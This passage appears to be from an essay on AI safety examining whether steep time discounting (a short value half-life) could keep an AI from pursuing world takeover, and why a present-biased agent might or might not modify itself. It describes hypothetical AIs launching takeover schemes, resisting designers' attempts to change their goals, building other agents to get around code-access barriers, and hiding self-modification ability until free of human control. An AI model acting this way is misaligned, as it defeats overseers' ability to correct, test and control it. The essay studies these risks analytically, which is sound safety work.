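Since steep exponential discounting gives an agent no reason to correct itself, developers might choose to build it in. A participant in an online discussion of AI safety proposed giving an early AI a very short half-life of value, so that an outcome would lose half its weight with each, say, one second of delay. Such an AI might want as many paperclips as possible and know that a ten-minute phone call could start a scheme to take over the world. But if the scheme took half a year, the AI would ignore it and make paperclips in the ordinary way. Developers could lengthen the half-life as they grew more confident in the system.

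The proposer estimated that taking over the world would multiply the AI's output by about 10³⁰, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰. A takeover lasting more than 100 half-lives would therefore not be worth the AI's effort.

Another participant objected that a competent AI would experience the limit as something like weakness of will and try to remove it. The proposer replied that the discounting would be part of what the AI wanted. An AI that wants results now gains nothing now by becoming more patient. The proposer added that this holds only if equal delays always reduce a result's weight by the same proportion, because otherwise the AI would alter itself so that its later choices matched its present ones. A third participant had defended hyperbolic discounting in the same way, but agreed after working through the algebra that an otherwise rational agent would modify itself to remove it.

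The half-life has to be short enough for safety but long enough for useful work. If it is one second, 100 half-lives pass in under two minutes, but the AI has almost no interest in finishing an hour-long task. If it is one hour, the AI can care about an afternoon's work, but any takeover achievable in less than about four days might be worth attempting. An overseer's approval, as in MONA, could still give a very short-sighted agent a reason to take useful steps.

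Participants also pointed out ways a short half-life could fail. If the AI gives up nothing by starting a long scheme, even a tiny weight on the result is enough reason to start. A series of short plans can add up to a long one if each quickly produces both paperclips and the power to make more. Bostrom's machine, which doubles an investment in five periods, is worth buying only if the half-life is longer than five periods. The half-life is 6.6 periods when δ is 0.9 and 1.9 when δ is 0.7. An AI might pursue a one-in-a-million chance of sending 10³⁰ paperclips back in time, since discounting wouldn't reduce the value of paperclips that arrived now.

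Lengthening the half-life later could be difficult too. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that judges the future by its current goals will resist its designers' attempts to change them. A more patient version of the AI would spend some of its effort on the distant future, so the current version would expect fewer paperclips in the next few seconds. This gives it a reason to resist the change, though perhaps a weak one, because most of the effects would come too late to matter to it.

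### Why a present-biased agent might not change

A naive agent wouldn't give up anything to bind itself. At time 0 it values the project at +2 and assumes it will carry the project out. It might learn otherwise from its record of abandoned plans, but an AI agent that starts each task without memory of earlier ones may never notice the pattern.

Binding also requires a sacrifice, and present bias makes the agent reluctant to make it immediately. The project brings a net gain of 4 units, but at time 0 the agent values that gain at only 2, so it would refuse to give up 3 units then to secure it. It would agree at time 0 to give up 3 units at time 1, because it values that later loss at only 1.5.

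A present-biased agent may also put off changing itself, as the household in the earlier example put off joining a pension plan. A sophisticated agent would delay only briefly, but one that only partly understood its bias could keep expecting to make the change tomorrow and never make it. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that won't spare the few nanoseconds the change would take because it is racing to capture resources in an expanding universe.

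Some agents may lack the means to change. Their developers may have blocked access to their code, although Omohundro expects an AI to look for ways around such barriers, such as building another agent to do what it can't. A language model also has no single number β that it could edit. Mráz and Shenk's strongest edit towards patience also made the model's travel plans worse, and an agent that retrained itself to be more patient would also risk changing its other goals or abilities. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, including those that its own self-improvement would produce. An agent that couldn't predict what a more patient version of itself would do might stay as it is for a similar reason.

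But an agent can bind itself without changing its preferences. At time 0, the agent in the project example could schedule a program to do the work at time 1, or hand the job to another agent. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might even reduce its later self's intelligence or access to information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the earlier plan. In these cases, the agent would still be present-biased, but the bias would no longer determine whether the project got done.

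Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AGI might postpone the change until humans no longer controlled it, to avoid revealing that it could alter itself. If developers tested such an agent and it didn't try to correct its bias, they couldn't conclude that it never would.
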